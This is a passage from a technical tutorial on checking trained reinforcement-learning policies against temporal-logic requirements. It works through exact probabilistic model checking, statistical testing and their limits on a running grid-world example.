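| long route | 2 3 2 2 1 2 2 3 2 | 0.5 |

Deadlines are scored the same way. Let e be the number of moves to B, and score "in B" as 0.5 − e. For "reach B within 4 steps", the short route scores 0.5. The long route has only reached A by then, two moves from B, so it scores −1.5. With a deadline of 7 steps, the long route scores −0.5 because it is still one move from B.

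The two complete routes get the same avoidance score, even though the long route was meant to be the cautious one, because G uses only the worst moment and both routes pass through A, which lies next to H. The score also measures distance from H rather than the risk of entering it. The agent may slip into H when it leaves A by going east on the short route, but not when it goes north on the long route, because that move never slips.

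Averaging over the run would distinguish the two routes, giving 0.9 for the short one and about 1.6 for the long one. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) is one of several works that base scores on averages. But a plain average like the one above no longer guarantees the right sign. The run that entered H averages 0.5, which would wrongly count as a pass.

### Following the parts of a formula

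When a run fails, it helps to know which part of the requirement failed. *Pointwise-in-Time Diagnostics for Reinforcement Learning During Training and Runtime* (Brindise, Posada-Moreno and colleagues, 2024) gives each rule a status at every step. A rule is *active* while what happens next can still affect it, *satisfied* at the step that completes it, and *inactive* when it has no further bearing on the run. If the run as a whole breaks the rule, the rule is marked *violated*.

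On the long route, ¬b U a is active until the agent reaches A, where it is satisfied, and is inactive afterward. F b is active until the agent reaches B. G¬h is active throughout and is satisfied at the last step.

This method judges a run only after it is complete. In the run that reaches B before A, ¬b U a has the status "violated" from the first cell, six moves before the agent reaches B, because the status depends on the whole trace. A monitor would show when the violation occurs. Brindise and colleagues list the need for complete trajectories as a limitation.

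They tried the method on a treasure-hunt grid in which the agent collects a key, opens a door and goes to a chest. They saved the agent at each stage of training and ran each saved version 100 times. The average reward rose at iteration 20, and the statuses help explain why. In a sample of 25 runs from that iteration, most agents picked up the key but only one then opened the door. By iteration 40, 11 of 25 opened the door, 7 of them within ten steps of getting the key.

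At iteration 32, agents took less time on average to reach the chest than to open the door, although the chest is behind the door and no single run can reach it first. This happened because only two runs reached the chest, and both happened to be quick. An average over successful runs is hard to interpret without the number of successes.

They also applied the method to a Minecraft agent over a run of 3,400 steps. At step 600, the rule for making a stone pickaxe was still active. The status of its parts showed that the agent had a stick but no cobblestone, which is much easier to act on than a verdict of "undecided".

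*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) combines scores with monitors. In its version of LTLf, a proposition can have any value from 0 to 1. For a pole balanced on a cart, "balanced" is 1 when the pole is upright and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, so at 0.1 radians it is about 0.52. The monitor stores running minimums and maximums and outputs a score at every step, which the agent receives as its reward. If the agent breaks a safety rule, the monitor blocks all positive reward for the rest of the run.

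They compared these monitors with yes-or-no ones in 12 environments, using a separate measure of how much of the task the agent completed over the course of training. In *Acrobot*, where an agent swings up a jointed arm, this measure was 95% with scores and 5% without. In the grid worlds, the gain was small or absent. They say that the scores always did at least as well, but in *Frozen Lake* the yes-or-no monitor did better, with 62% against 59%. They attribute the weak results in small grids to using a plain count of moves to the goal, which ignores obstacles and draws the agent toward dead ends, a weakness shared by the calculation above.

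### When the logic is right and the verdict is wrong

All these methods judge the trace, so they are only as good as the trace. Consider a run in which the agent takes the short route to A, slips into H at (3,1), steps back north into A and carries on east to B. Its true trace is

∅ ∅ {a} {h} {a} ∅ {b}

and it violates the requirement at the fourth position.

If the labelling function does not mark (3,1) as forbidden, the fourth label set is empty, the monitor ends in "both visited in order", and the run passes. Rechecking the formula would not reveal the mistake, but in a small grid one can print the label of every cell and compare it with the map.

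That is impossible when the labels come from cameras or other sensors, and the errors are then harder to predict. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the learned modules that turn sensor data into propositions as often brittle and a poor match for the intended meaning. If a detector wrongly reports A even once, the monitor moves permanently to "A visited", so the agent can go straight to B and pass. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) gives a similar case in which an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. If it mistakes another mineral for gold, it sets off for the depot and fails the task.

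Small error rates add up over a run. Suppose a detector wrongly reports H in 1% of steps, independently each time. A clean run of nine cells then has a 1 − 0.99⁹ ≈ 9% chance of being judged a violation, and a clean run of 100 cells has a 63% chance.

Parac (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, learns reward machines from uncertain labels. A reward machine is a state machine, much like the monitor above, that outputs rewards. The learning method favors the label histories with the least uncertainty. Agents trained this way did about as well as agents with handwritten reward machines. This helps with training, but a tester who wants a reliable verdict still needs to know how often the labels are wrong.

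A trace can also leave out something that happened. Suppose the labels in the slipping run are all correct, but the software records only every other state. The recorded trace is then ∅ {a} {a} {b}, which omits the visit to H. Skipping states can also make a successful run look like a failure. For example, recording only every third cell of the long route misses both A and B.

In a grid world, recording every step solves this, but a robot moves continuously, so there is always some gap between samples. STL scores for sampled data also miss what happens in these gaps. In *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017), for example, the score for "always" is the minimum over the sampled times in the window. A large enough margin gives some protection. If the software records every other step and every recorded cell is at least two moves from H, the agent cannot have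 been in H in between. The slipping run fails this test because A is only one move from H.

Finally, the run may stop too early. With a limit of seven moves, the long route ends at (5,3), one step short of B. Counting this as a violation, as LTLf does, in effect adds a deadline to the requirement. Discarding undecided runs instead makes slow policies look better than they are.

Stopping a run early can make an avoidance requirement easier to satisfy. *Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) counts "never enter the lake" as satisfied if the agent has not entered it by the end of the episode, so an agent one step from the water when time runs out passes. For the same policy, a shorter step limit can only improve results for the avoidance formula G¬h and worsen those for the goal formula F b. A verdict on a finite run is hard to interpret unless the record also gives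 the step limit and shows whether the run reached it.

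## How can a trained policy be checked exactly in a grid world?

A monitor checks whether one run meets the requirement. In a small grid, probabilistic model checking can apply the same monitor to every run a policy could produce and add up the probabilities of those that pass. It requires the grid's transition probabilities and a way to query the policy for its action in any state. It doesn't require analyzing the network's weights, so the size of the network affects only how long each query takes.

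### From a network to a probability

1. Start in the initial state. Ask the policy for its action, then look up where that action can lead and with what probability.
2. Do the same in every new state that turns up, until there are no more. The result is the part of the induced Markov chain that the agent can reach.
3. Attach the monitor. Each state of the combined chain, called the product, is a pair made of a grid state and a monitor state. Whenever the agent moves, the monitor reads the new cell's labels and updates.
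4. Find the pairs whose outcome is already settled. Pairs that satisfy the requirement get probability 1. Pairs that violate it get 0, and so do pairs from which the agent can no longer reach a satisfying one.
5. For every other pair s, write the equation x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′), where the sum runs over the pairs s′ that can come next. Solve all the equations together. The satisfaction probability is the value of x at the start.

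If the policy's choice depends on how far the task has progressed, the first three steps happen together, and the policy takes the whole pair as input.

In the running example, suppose that a run ends when the agent reaches B after A or violates the requirement. The monitor state "both visited in order" then counts as satisfied, because nothing can happen later to break G ¬h. With 15 cells and 4 monitor states there are 60 possible pairs, but the short route reaches only nine:

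| Cell | Monitor state | Next cell | Satisfaction probability from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | nothing visited | (2,2), or (1,1) after a slip | 0.857 |
| (1,1) | nothing visited | (1,2) | 0.857 |
| (2,2) | nothing visited | A, or H after a slip | 0.857 |
| (3,2) = A | A visited | (4,2), or H after a slip | 0.9025 |
| (4,2) | A visited | B, or H after a slip | 0.95 |
| (5,2) = B | both visited in order | end | 1 |
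| the three cells of H | violated | end | 0 |

The last column is easiest to fill in from the bottom. The value from (4,2) is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. From A it is 0.95² = 0.9025, and from (2,2) it is 0.95³ ≈ 0.857. A slip at the start leads back to the start by way of (1,1), so its value x has to be found by solving x = 0.95 × 0.857 + 0.05x, which gives x = 0.857. The short route's value is below 1 only because three of its moves pass above forbidden cells.

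The long route reaches eleven pairs, none of them violated, and B can be reached from all of them. In a finite Markov chain, an event that is possible from every reachable state eventually happens with probability 1, so the long route scores exactly 1.

If the requirement has a deadline, the computer follows the chain forward for the number of steps allowed. With 8 moves, the long route succeeds with probability 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.815, while the short route still succeeds with probability about 0.857. With 10 moves, an agent on the long route can recover from one slip, which raises its probability of success to 0.977.

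### Why the long route needs memory

The long route needs a different action at (3,3) before and after the visit to A, but a policy that depends only on the current cell takes the same action both times.

If it always goes south there, the agent moves back and forth between (3,3) and A forever and scores 0. Step 4 comes before the equations because of cases like this. The two pairs in the loop give x = y and y = x, which hold whenever x and y are equal, so the computer must first determine that B can't be reached.

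If the policy always goes east at (3,3), the agent normally passes above A and reaches B before visiting A. It succeeds only when its first move east from (3,3) slips and lands it in A, so its probability of success is 0.05.

The best score with one fixed action per cell is 0.95. An agent can achieve it by walking east along the middle row into A, then going north and following the top row to B. On this route, the agent risks slipping into H only when it moves from (2,2) into A.

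In the product, (3,3) appears twice, once with "nothing visited" and once with "A visited". A policy that takes both the cell and this label as input can therefore follow the long route with no other memory. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) proves more generally that a best policy without memory on the product yields a best policy with finite memory on the original grid.

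### Requirements that never end

The requirement to patrol between A and B forever without entering H is written G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬h. A finite run can't show that the agent meets this requirement, so the product uses a Büchi automaton in place of the monitor. This is a state machine that reads infinite traces and accepts those that take it through certain marked states infinitely often.

With probability 1, an endless run of a finite Markov chain eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves, and then visits every state in that group infinitely often. Shao and Kwiatkowska explain that a run that has entered such a group satisfies the requirement with probability 1 if the group contains a marked state, and with probability 0 otherwise. Step 4 finds these groups, and step 5 computes the probability of reaching one that contains a marked state.

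An agent that patrols along the top row, moving down to visit A and B, scores 1. An agent that patrols along the middle row makes two risky moves on every trip from A to B, so it survives ten trips with probability 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and scores 0 over an endless patrol.

The automaton also has to be compatible with the probabilities. For a formula such as F G a, a Büchi automaton has to guess when the agent has entered A for the last time, and a guess has no probability. One solution is a Rabin automaton, which is deterministic but has a more complicated acceptance rule. Shao and Kwiatkowska use a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which guesses only in its initial part, and let the policy make the guess as an extra action.

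They used exact checks to compare training methods. In one task, an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake, the agent had to keep returning to one of two camps and never fall into a hole. They exported the induced chain to the model checker PRISM, which computed the exact satisfaction probability, so luck in test runs did not affect the comparison. They averaged the results over 100 training runs. Their best methods converged to the optimal policy after about 150,000 training steps, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge at 1.2 million.

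### What PCTL can say, and what the tools accept

Much of the work on trained policies uses a different logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), to state requirements. PCTL separates formulas about states from formulas about paths, and the operator P turns a path formula into a state formula. For example, P≥0.99(¬h U b) is true in a state if an agent starting there has at least a 0.99 probability of reaching B without touching H. In the grammar given in Katoen's lecture notes, *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, "next" and "until" apply only to state formulas.

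This rules out F(a ∧ F b), because the inner F b is a path formula inside another F with no P around it. The running requirement is not a PCTL formula either, because it joins three path formulas with "and".

One can make the ordering formula legal by adding a P, but that changes the meaning:

P≥p(F(a ∧ P≥q(F b))).

This formula holds if, with probability at least p, the agent reaches a cell of A from which it goes on to B with probability at least q. Suppose A has two cells and the agent enters each in half of its runs. From one cell it always goes on to B, and from the other it does so half the time. The probability of F(a ∧ F b) is then 0.75. In the PCTL version, the outer probability is 1 if q is at most 0.5 and 0.5 if q is higher, so no choice of q gives 0.75.

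PCTL's "until" operator alone can require an agent to reach a goal and avoid a region on the way there. P(¬h U b) is 0.857 for the short route and 1 for the long one. It is also 1 for the policy that always goes east at (3,3), even though that policy usually skips A, because A does not appear in the formula.

A common way around the restriction is to store the agent's progress as a variable in the model, which amounts to building the product by hand. If a variable records that the agent has visited A and then B, a single "eventually" about that variable is enough to check the order.

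Current tools don't need the trick. PRISM's *Property Specification*, a chapter of the model checker's manual, allows LTL formulas inside the P operator. In PRISM's notation the running requirement is

P=? [ (G !"h") & (!"b" U "a") & (F "b") ]

where the question mark asks for the probability itself instead of a yes or no. Storm, the other widely used checker, also lists LTL among the properties it supports, and its latest version dates from May 2026.

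PRISM can compute the expected cost accumulated until an ordered task, such as F (goal=1 & F goal=2), is complete. If each move has a cost of 1, the long route takes about 8.4 moves on average. The short route has an infinite expected cost because PRISM defines it that way whenever the task might never be completed.

### Policies that choose at random

The tool COOL-MC connects trained policies to Storm. It queries the policy in each reachable state and adds only the states to which the chosen action can lead. The policy must be memoryless, so checking the long route would mean including the record of visits in the state.

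Many trained networks output a probability for each action instead of a single choice. COOL-MC originally checked such a network as if it always took its most likely action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extended it to the policy as it really behaves. They keep every action that has a nonzero probability and compute

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a),

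where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that action contributes 0.06 to the total.

The difference can be large. Suppose an agent on the long route has no memory, but at (3,3) goes south with probability 0.99 and east with probability 0.01. A check of the most likely actions sees it go south every time and gives a score of 0. In fact it visits A first in nearly every run and later happens to go east, so the true score is 1 − 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.9905. (It is a poor policy all the same, since it needs about 200 extra moves on average to get away from A.)

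Gross and Spieker found an error in the opposite direction. In an abstract version of the video game *Crazy Climber*, checking only the trained policy's most likely actions gave a collision probability of 0, while the exact check of the same policy gave 1. A likely reason is that the game can go on indefinitely, so even a small recurring chance of a bad move makes an eventual collision certain.

In the other two games, the shortcut and the exact check agreed to two digits, but the exact check needed far more computation. For *Avoidance*, a grid with two moving obstacles, it built 15,625 states instead of 625 and took 1,325 seconds instead of 1.5. Nearly all the time went into querying the policy and building the model.

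### Language models as policies

Any program that maps a state to an action can replace the network. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used language models. They wrote a prompt describing each state, including details such as the agent's position on the ice and the location of the holes, and asked for a single action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. When an answer contained no valid action, the program substituted a default action, so the check covers the model, the prompt and the fallback rule together.

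They tested five small open models on three tasks and compared them with networks trained by reinforcement learning. The numbers are exact failure probabilities:

| Task | Failure | Five language models | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | falls into the water | 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.96, 0 | 0.18 |
| Taxi on a grid | runs out of fuel | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Stock trading | goes bankrupt | 0.15, 0, 0, 0, no result in 5 hours | 0 |

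These models were small even for 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The time needed for checking is a more lasting problem. On Frozen Lake, which has 17 states, one model that reasoned at length before answering took over four hours to check, while another took three seconds.

The single 0 on Frozen Lake is the lowest value in its row, but it comes from an agent that can't have reached the goal. The model's induced chain had only 4 reachable states and 10 transitions, and the goal is six moves from the start. A model that outputs "up" in every cell of the top row would produce exactly these counts. The agent would push against the wall and slide left and right forever, which satisfies the requirement "never fall into the water".

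### A bad policy or a hard grid?

A score of 0.857 is hard to interpret without knowing the highest probability that any policy could achieve, usually written Pmax. A model checker can compute Pmax by leaving the choice of actions open instead of fixing it to the trained policy.

In the running example Pmax is 1, so a better policy could avoid the short route's 0.143 chance of failure. Now suppose a wall closes off the top row. Every path to B then includes the same three risky moves, and Pmax falls to 0.857. The short route still scores 0.857, which is now the best any policy can achieve.

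Shao and Kwiatkowska use a grid with a gate that sends the agent in one of two directions at random. Only one direction allows the agent to complete the task, so training cannot raise the score above the probability that the gate sends the agent that way.

*Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports a maximum probability (Pmax) of 0.822 for reaching the goal on Frozen Lake. The trained network in the 2025 comparison fell into the water with probability 0.18. If it reached the goal in the remaining runs, it was about as good as a policy can be, and its falls were due to the slippery ice. A policy has to be compared with the best possible score for the whole requirement. Judged only on staying out of the water, the same network is far from the best, since an agent that pushes against the top wall never falls in.

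In *Freeway*, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, Gross and Spieker's trained agent got across with probability 0.7. Checking the game without a policy gave an upper bound of 1 on that probability, which suggests that the failed crossings were due to the agent's choices rather than the traffic.

### Networks written by a language model

Gross also used exact checks to produce policies. A language model reads the description of the environment and the requirement, then writes every weight of a small neural network in its answer. It may then correct the network using a list of states where the network's action is not optimal. COOL-MC and Storm then compute the probability that the network satisfies the requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and some of the network's choices, and tries again.

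He tested two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on Frozen Lake, a 5 × 5 taxi grid and a stock-trading task, running each model three times on each task. All 18 networks reached the best achievable probability before any correction.

The accuracy of individual actions predicted this score poorly. In the taxi task, two networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states but still completed both jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes did not affect the outcome, and many were in states the taxi never enters.

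The opposite happened when Gross added a safety rule. The taxi had to complete two jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with fewer than 4 units of fuel:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2).

In one run, the first network satisfied the safety rule with probability 1, although it chose optimal actions in only 37.9% of states. The language model then corrected it against the list of optimal actions. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the satisfaction probability dropped to 0. A single wrong action can cause such a drop if it occurs in a state that the taxi always passes through. Storm's check exposed the failure, and one round of feedback brought the probability back to 1. All six runs with the safety rule eventually produced a network that satisfied it.

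Four of the six taxi networks from the first experiment also satisfied the rule, although they had not been trained to keep fuel in reserve. The other two satisfied it with probability 0, despite perfect scores on the original task.

The samples are small, and all the networks have at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Gross also notes that the language models may have seen these environments or related policies in training. This limits what we can conclude from the results about the language models' skill, but it doesn't affect the verdicts on the networks, which depend only on the finished weights.

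### When the model of the grid is wrong

The computed probability is exact only for the grid as modeled. If moves east actually fail 10% of the time instead of the modeled 5%, the short route's probability of satisfying the requirement drops to 0.9³ = 0.729, while the long route's remains 1.

A mistake about the kind of slip can distort the result more. If a failed move throws the agent two cells south instead of one, three of the long route's moves along the top row become as dangerous as those on the short route, and the long route's score falls from 1 to 0.857. This error can't be detected from the original calculation. Marzari and colleagues list as an open problem that most methods assume the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, when real systems face disturbances and change over time.

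The result also holds for only one map. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs and checked them, unchanged, on the same grid with three jobs. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and the other two with probability 0. Those two failed in the states after the second job, which the original requirement did not cover. In a benchmark like LetterWorld, which places its letters at random, an exact check would have to be repeated for every layout.

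Even if the map is correct, an agent can score 1 and still cause harm that the formula doesn't mention.

### Too many states

The running example has 15 cells, but the number of states multiplies with every moving object and every other quantity the model must track. *Avoidance* has 15,625 (25³) states, one for each way to place an agent and two obstacles on a 25-cell grid. A third obstacle would bring this to about 390,000, and a fourth to almost ten million. Gross's taxi grid also has 25 cells, but with fuel, passenger and job count included, the model Storm built has 8,560 states for two jobs and 16,496 for three.

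The monitor multiplies the number of states again, by at most four in the running example. For LTL in general, Marzari and colleagues warn that the product can be exponentially larger than the original system.

Storm's developers say that most techniques must hold the full system in memory and solve enormous sets of equations. Compact representations that exploit regularity in the system sometimes make much larger models possible. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes one such analysis, of the Bluetooth protocol, whose models had more than 10¹⁰ states. A neural network may have little regularity to exploit, and querying it 10¹⁰ times would be slow anyway. Beyond a certain size, estimating the probability from sampled runs is often the only practical choice.

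Memory inside the policy causes a related problem. A record of which regions the agent has visited adds only a few states. But a recurrent network carries a long list of numbers from step to step, and each new history can produce a different list, and so another state to check. Marzari and colleagues count verifying such policies among the field's main open challenges.

Within these limits, the method also works outside grids. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to policies for maintaining a network of bridges, and *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies it to treatment decisions in intensive care. In the sepsis study, the tool automatically labeled hundreds of numbered patient states using rules about the patient's observations.

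### Merging states

Abstraction reduces the number of states by treating many states as one. It also lets exact methods work on continuous state spaces, which have infinitely many states.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning on Abstract Domains*, divide the state space into boxes and train the network on boxes instead of exact states, so it must take the same action everywhere within a box. In their example, a car on a hill has a position between 0 and 0.2 and a velocity between 0 and 0.02. After it accelerates, its position is between 0.11 and 0.39 and its velocity between 0.015 and 0.025. These ranges overlap four boxes, so the abstract model includes a transition to each of them. The program Spot then checks an LTL formula on this finite model.

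The abstract model contains every path the real system can take, and usually some that it can't. If no abstract path violates the formula, no real path does, but a violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm.

Merging (2,2) and (2,3) in the running example would have the same effect. A move east from the merged cell might start at (2,2), where a slip leads into H, so the abstract model would contain a violation even for the long route, which goes east only from (2,3).

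Smaller boxes produce fewer false alarms but more states. Jin and colleagues found that they also gave better-performing networks, though verification took more computation. Their method assumes that each action has one known result, apart from a bounded disturbance. It checks whether all paths meet the requirement, but doesn't compute the probability of meeting it.

### Checking one step or many

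The methods so far follow the policy through the grid, which Marzari and colleagues call multi-step verification. The more mature tools use a simpler, step-wise check. They determine whether the network could output an unsafe action for any input within a given range, without considering what happens next. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the check must show that the network never outputs "forward" for any sensor reading within the expected noise.

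One approach searches for an input that makes the network break the rule. Any counterexample it finds is useful for debugging, but the problem is NP-hard, and in the worst case the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Another approach calculates a range that is certain to contain all the network's possible outputs. This is faster, but the range may be too wide to show whether the network follows the rule.

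Neither approach needs the environment's transition probabilities. This is a big advantage for a policy that receives a camera image or distance readings, because there are too many possible inputs to list. In the running example, one can list all the cells.

A suitable step-wise rule there would be "never go east from a cell directly above H". The short route breaks this rule in three cells, and the long route obeys it. But the policy that always goes east at (3,3) also obeys it, yet meets the full requirement with probability 0.05. An agent that never leaves the start obeys the rule too. A step-wise rule can ban a dangerous move, but whether the agent visits A before B depends on the whole run.

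Step-wise checks can also be too strict, since they count bad actions in states the agent never reaches. The taxi networks with 39% accuracy would do badly on a step-wise test, but they completed the task every time.

A third type of check computes the whole set of inputs for which the network chooses an unsafe action. Developers can use this set to decide where to collect more training data or add a safeguard. On an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact calculation took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found about 90% of the unsafe set in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmark for such a comparison in multi-step verification.

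## What can a limited number of test runs show?

Statistical model checking replaces the exact calculation with test runs, which makes it practical for grids with too many states to list. The tester runs the policy many times, judges each run with the monitor and counts the passes. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) explains that the result is a range for the satisfaction probability. The range may miss the true probability, but the tester can make the chance of that as small as desired. The method needs a simulator, but not the environment's transition probabilities.

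### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the true satisfaction probability is p, and a fraction p̂ of n independent runs pass. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

To keep this chance below some small number δ, make the right-hand side at most δ and solve for n:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.689. A margin of 0.01 requires 3.689 / 0.0002, or 18,445 runs. A margin of 0.05 requires 738 runs, and a margin of 0.1 requires 185. The formula doesn't include the size of the grid. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to opinion polls, whose precision depends on sample size, not population size.

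Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of passes. It needs at most 9,701 runs for the same margin and confidence, with the worst case being a policy that passes half the time. For policies that nearly always pass or nearly always fail, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval.

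The 95% confidence interval in many textbooks is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the fraction of n runs that pass. It can be unreliable. If all 20 of 20 runs pass, its width is zero, which implies that the policy never fails. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of existing tools. Of the eight tools that work with a fixed number of runs, PRISM and two others used methods that can be wrong more often than stated. So did eight of the ten tools that keep sampling until they reach a given margin of error.

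A common mistake when estimating how often an agent meets a requirement is to recompute the confidence interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval then loses its guarantee, because its width depends on the results so far, and misleading early results can make it narrow enough to stop. It is safer to choose the number of runs before starting.

### What a clean record shows

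If a policy fails with probability q, it passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for q gives the highest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs without a violation | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A handy approximation is 3/n. (The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval is slightly more cautious and gives 3.6% after 100 runs, because it reserves half of the allowed error for the other side.)

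The short route in the running example fails 14% of the time, but it still has a 21% chance of passing 10 runs in a row and about a 4.6% chance (0.857²⁰) of passing 20. Ten clean runs are therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

A clean record is even weaker evidence if someone picks it out after the tests. Suppose a developer saves 20 versions of an agent during training, each as risky as the short route, and tests each version 20 times. The probability that at least one version has a clean record is 61%.

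D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, deal with this problem by dividing the allowed error among all the comparisons. For 20 policies, each test would use δ = 0.0025 instead of 0.05. With Hoeffding's inequality and a margin of 0.01, the number of runs per policy rises from 18,445 to about 33,400, which is less than double because the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

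### A neural network on a racetrack

*Deep Statistical Model Checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to trained neural networks. (Gros is not the Gross who works on COOL-MC.) The study is several years old and its networks are small, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but its findings about how to test a policy are still useful.

The test environment was Racetrack, in which an agent drives a car across a grid with walls. At each step, the agent can change the car's velocity by at most one unit in each direction. In the noisy version, each action has a one-in-five chance of failing, which leaves the velocity unchanged. The requirement is ¬crashed U goal, meaning that the car must reach the goal without crashing first.

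A statistical model checker called modes simulated the car, using the network to choose each action. It estimated the probability of success from every cell of the track, with a margin of error of 0.01 at 95% confidence. The researchers drew the results as a colored map. At that confidence level, up to one cell in twenty could be off by more than the margin, but a whole region of cells with low estimates is hard to explain by chance.

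On the smallest track, the best network's probability of crashing was mostly below 0.1. On the other two tracks, it was above 0.5 from large parts of each track. The maps also showed problems that the average reward did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, one network's average reward rose slightly, but its probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25 in an area near the start. Another network started every training run at the starting line of a ring-shaped track. It happened to find the bottom route first and never learned to drive on the top half.

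The researchers also made the road more slippery than in training, so that half of all actions failed. An exact model checker computed the best achievable probabilities for comparison. The network matched them only near the goal, so the slippery road alone did not explain its failures.

Later experiments divided the track into smaller and smaller cells, up to almost 150 million states, but the number of runs needed from each starting cell barely increased. It depended much more on the network's quality. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always succeeded took few runs to assess, while half-trained ones took many.

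Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, 2023) report that researchers have since used the method to improve trained policies and built it into a toolbox for training and checking agents. They note that the method treats the network as a black box but needs an executable formal model of the task. Hartmanns and Klauck (*The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*) compare the method on Racetrack with exact model checking and with an approach that samples policies at random instead of training one. D'Argenio and colleagues extend this random sampling to trade-offs between several objectives. Their approach can guarantee that the trade-offs it finds are achievable, but not that they are the best, because the sample may have missed a better policy.

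### One fatal cell

Counting how often a trained network chooses the same action as a known good policy can be a misleading substitute for test runs. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (Chakraborty, Raskin and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical network on *Frozen Lake* that agrees with an expert in every state except one, where it walks into a hole. If most runs pass through that state, most runs fail despite the near-perfect agreement.

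The running example has 21 combinations of cell and progress in which the agent still has a decision to make. A policy could match the long route in 20 of them (95%) but go south instead of north once it reaches A. Since moves south never slip, this policy would enter H in every run that reaches A, and its satisfaction probability would be 0.

The opposite error is also possible. The taxi networks, for example, rarely chose the optimal action but always completed the task. Test runs account for both errors automatically.

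Chakraborty and colleagues therefore evaluated their networks by simulation. They also used the simulated runs to improve training. Their program ran the current network, found states where its output was far from the expert's, added those states to the training data and trained the network again. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a network trained this way to avoid ghosts stayed safe in 58% of games, compared with 18% for a network trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data and 70% for the expert.

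### When the requirement has no deadline

Every test run has to stop. If the requirement includes a deadline, such as "reach B within 100 steps", the tester can run each test to the deadline and apply the bounds above without knowing anything about the environment. Without a deadline, a run that has not succeeded when the tester stops it might have succeeded later.

The earlier memoryless policy, which goes east at (3,3) only one time in a hundred, nearly always completes the task eventually. But after visiting A and returning to (3,3) 50 times, it still has a 62% chance of being in the loop between the two cells. From the trace of such a run alone, a tester could not tell it apart from a policy that always goes south and never leaves the loop.

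A tester can judge from a finite run whether a loop is likely to be permanent if they know a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition, as Daca and colleagues assume. Say the limit is 0.01 and the agent has visited every state in a loop 500 times without leaving. If the loop had an exit, the agent would have had at most a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of missing it. The program can then stop the run and treat the loop as permanent. Because it decides this separately for each run, most runs can end early.

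A step limit chosen in advance to be safe for every possible environment would be impractically long. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) defines the ε-recurrence time as the number of steps after which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of some inescapable group twice. By then, the run's long-term behavior is usually clear. For 15 states, a smallest transition probability of 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the paper's upper bound on this time is about 5 × 10²¹ steps. The long route takes about 8.4 moves on average, so the worst case can be much longer than the typical one.

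Perez and colleagues separate the error in the estimate that comes from cutting runs short from the error that comes from having too few runs. If each is at most 0.01, the total is at most 0.02. Extra runs reduce only the error from having too few. An agent that patrols forever along the middle row between A and B will eventually enter H, but it survives a single trip from A to B with probability 0.90. A million tests of one trip each would confirm the 0.90 very precisely, but they would not measure whether the agent stays out of H when it patrols forever.

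### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

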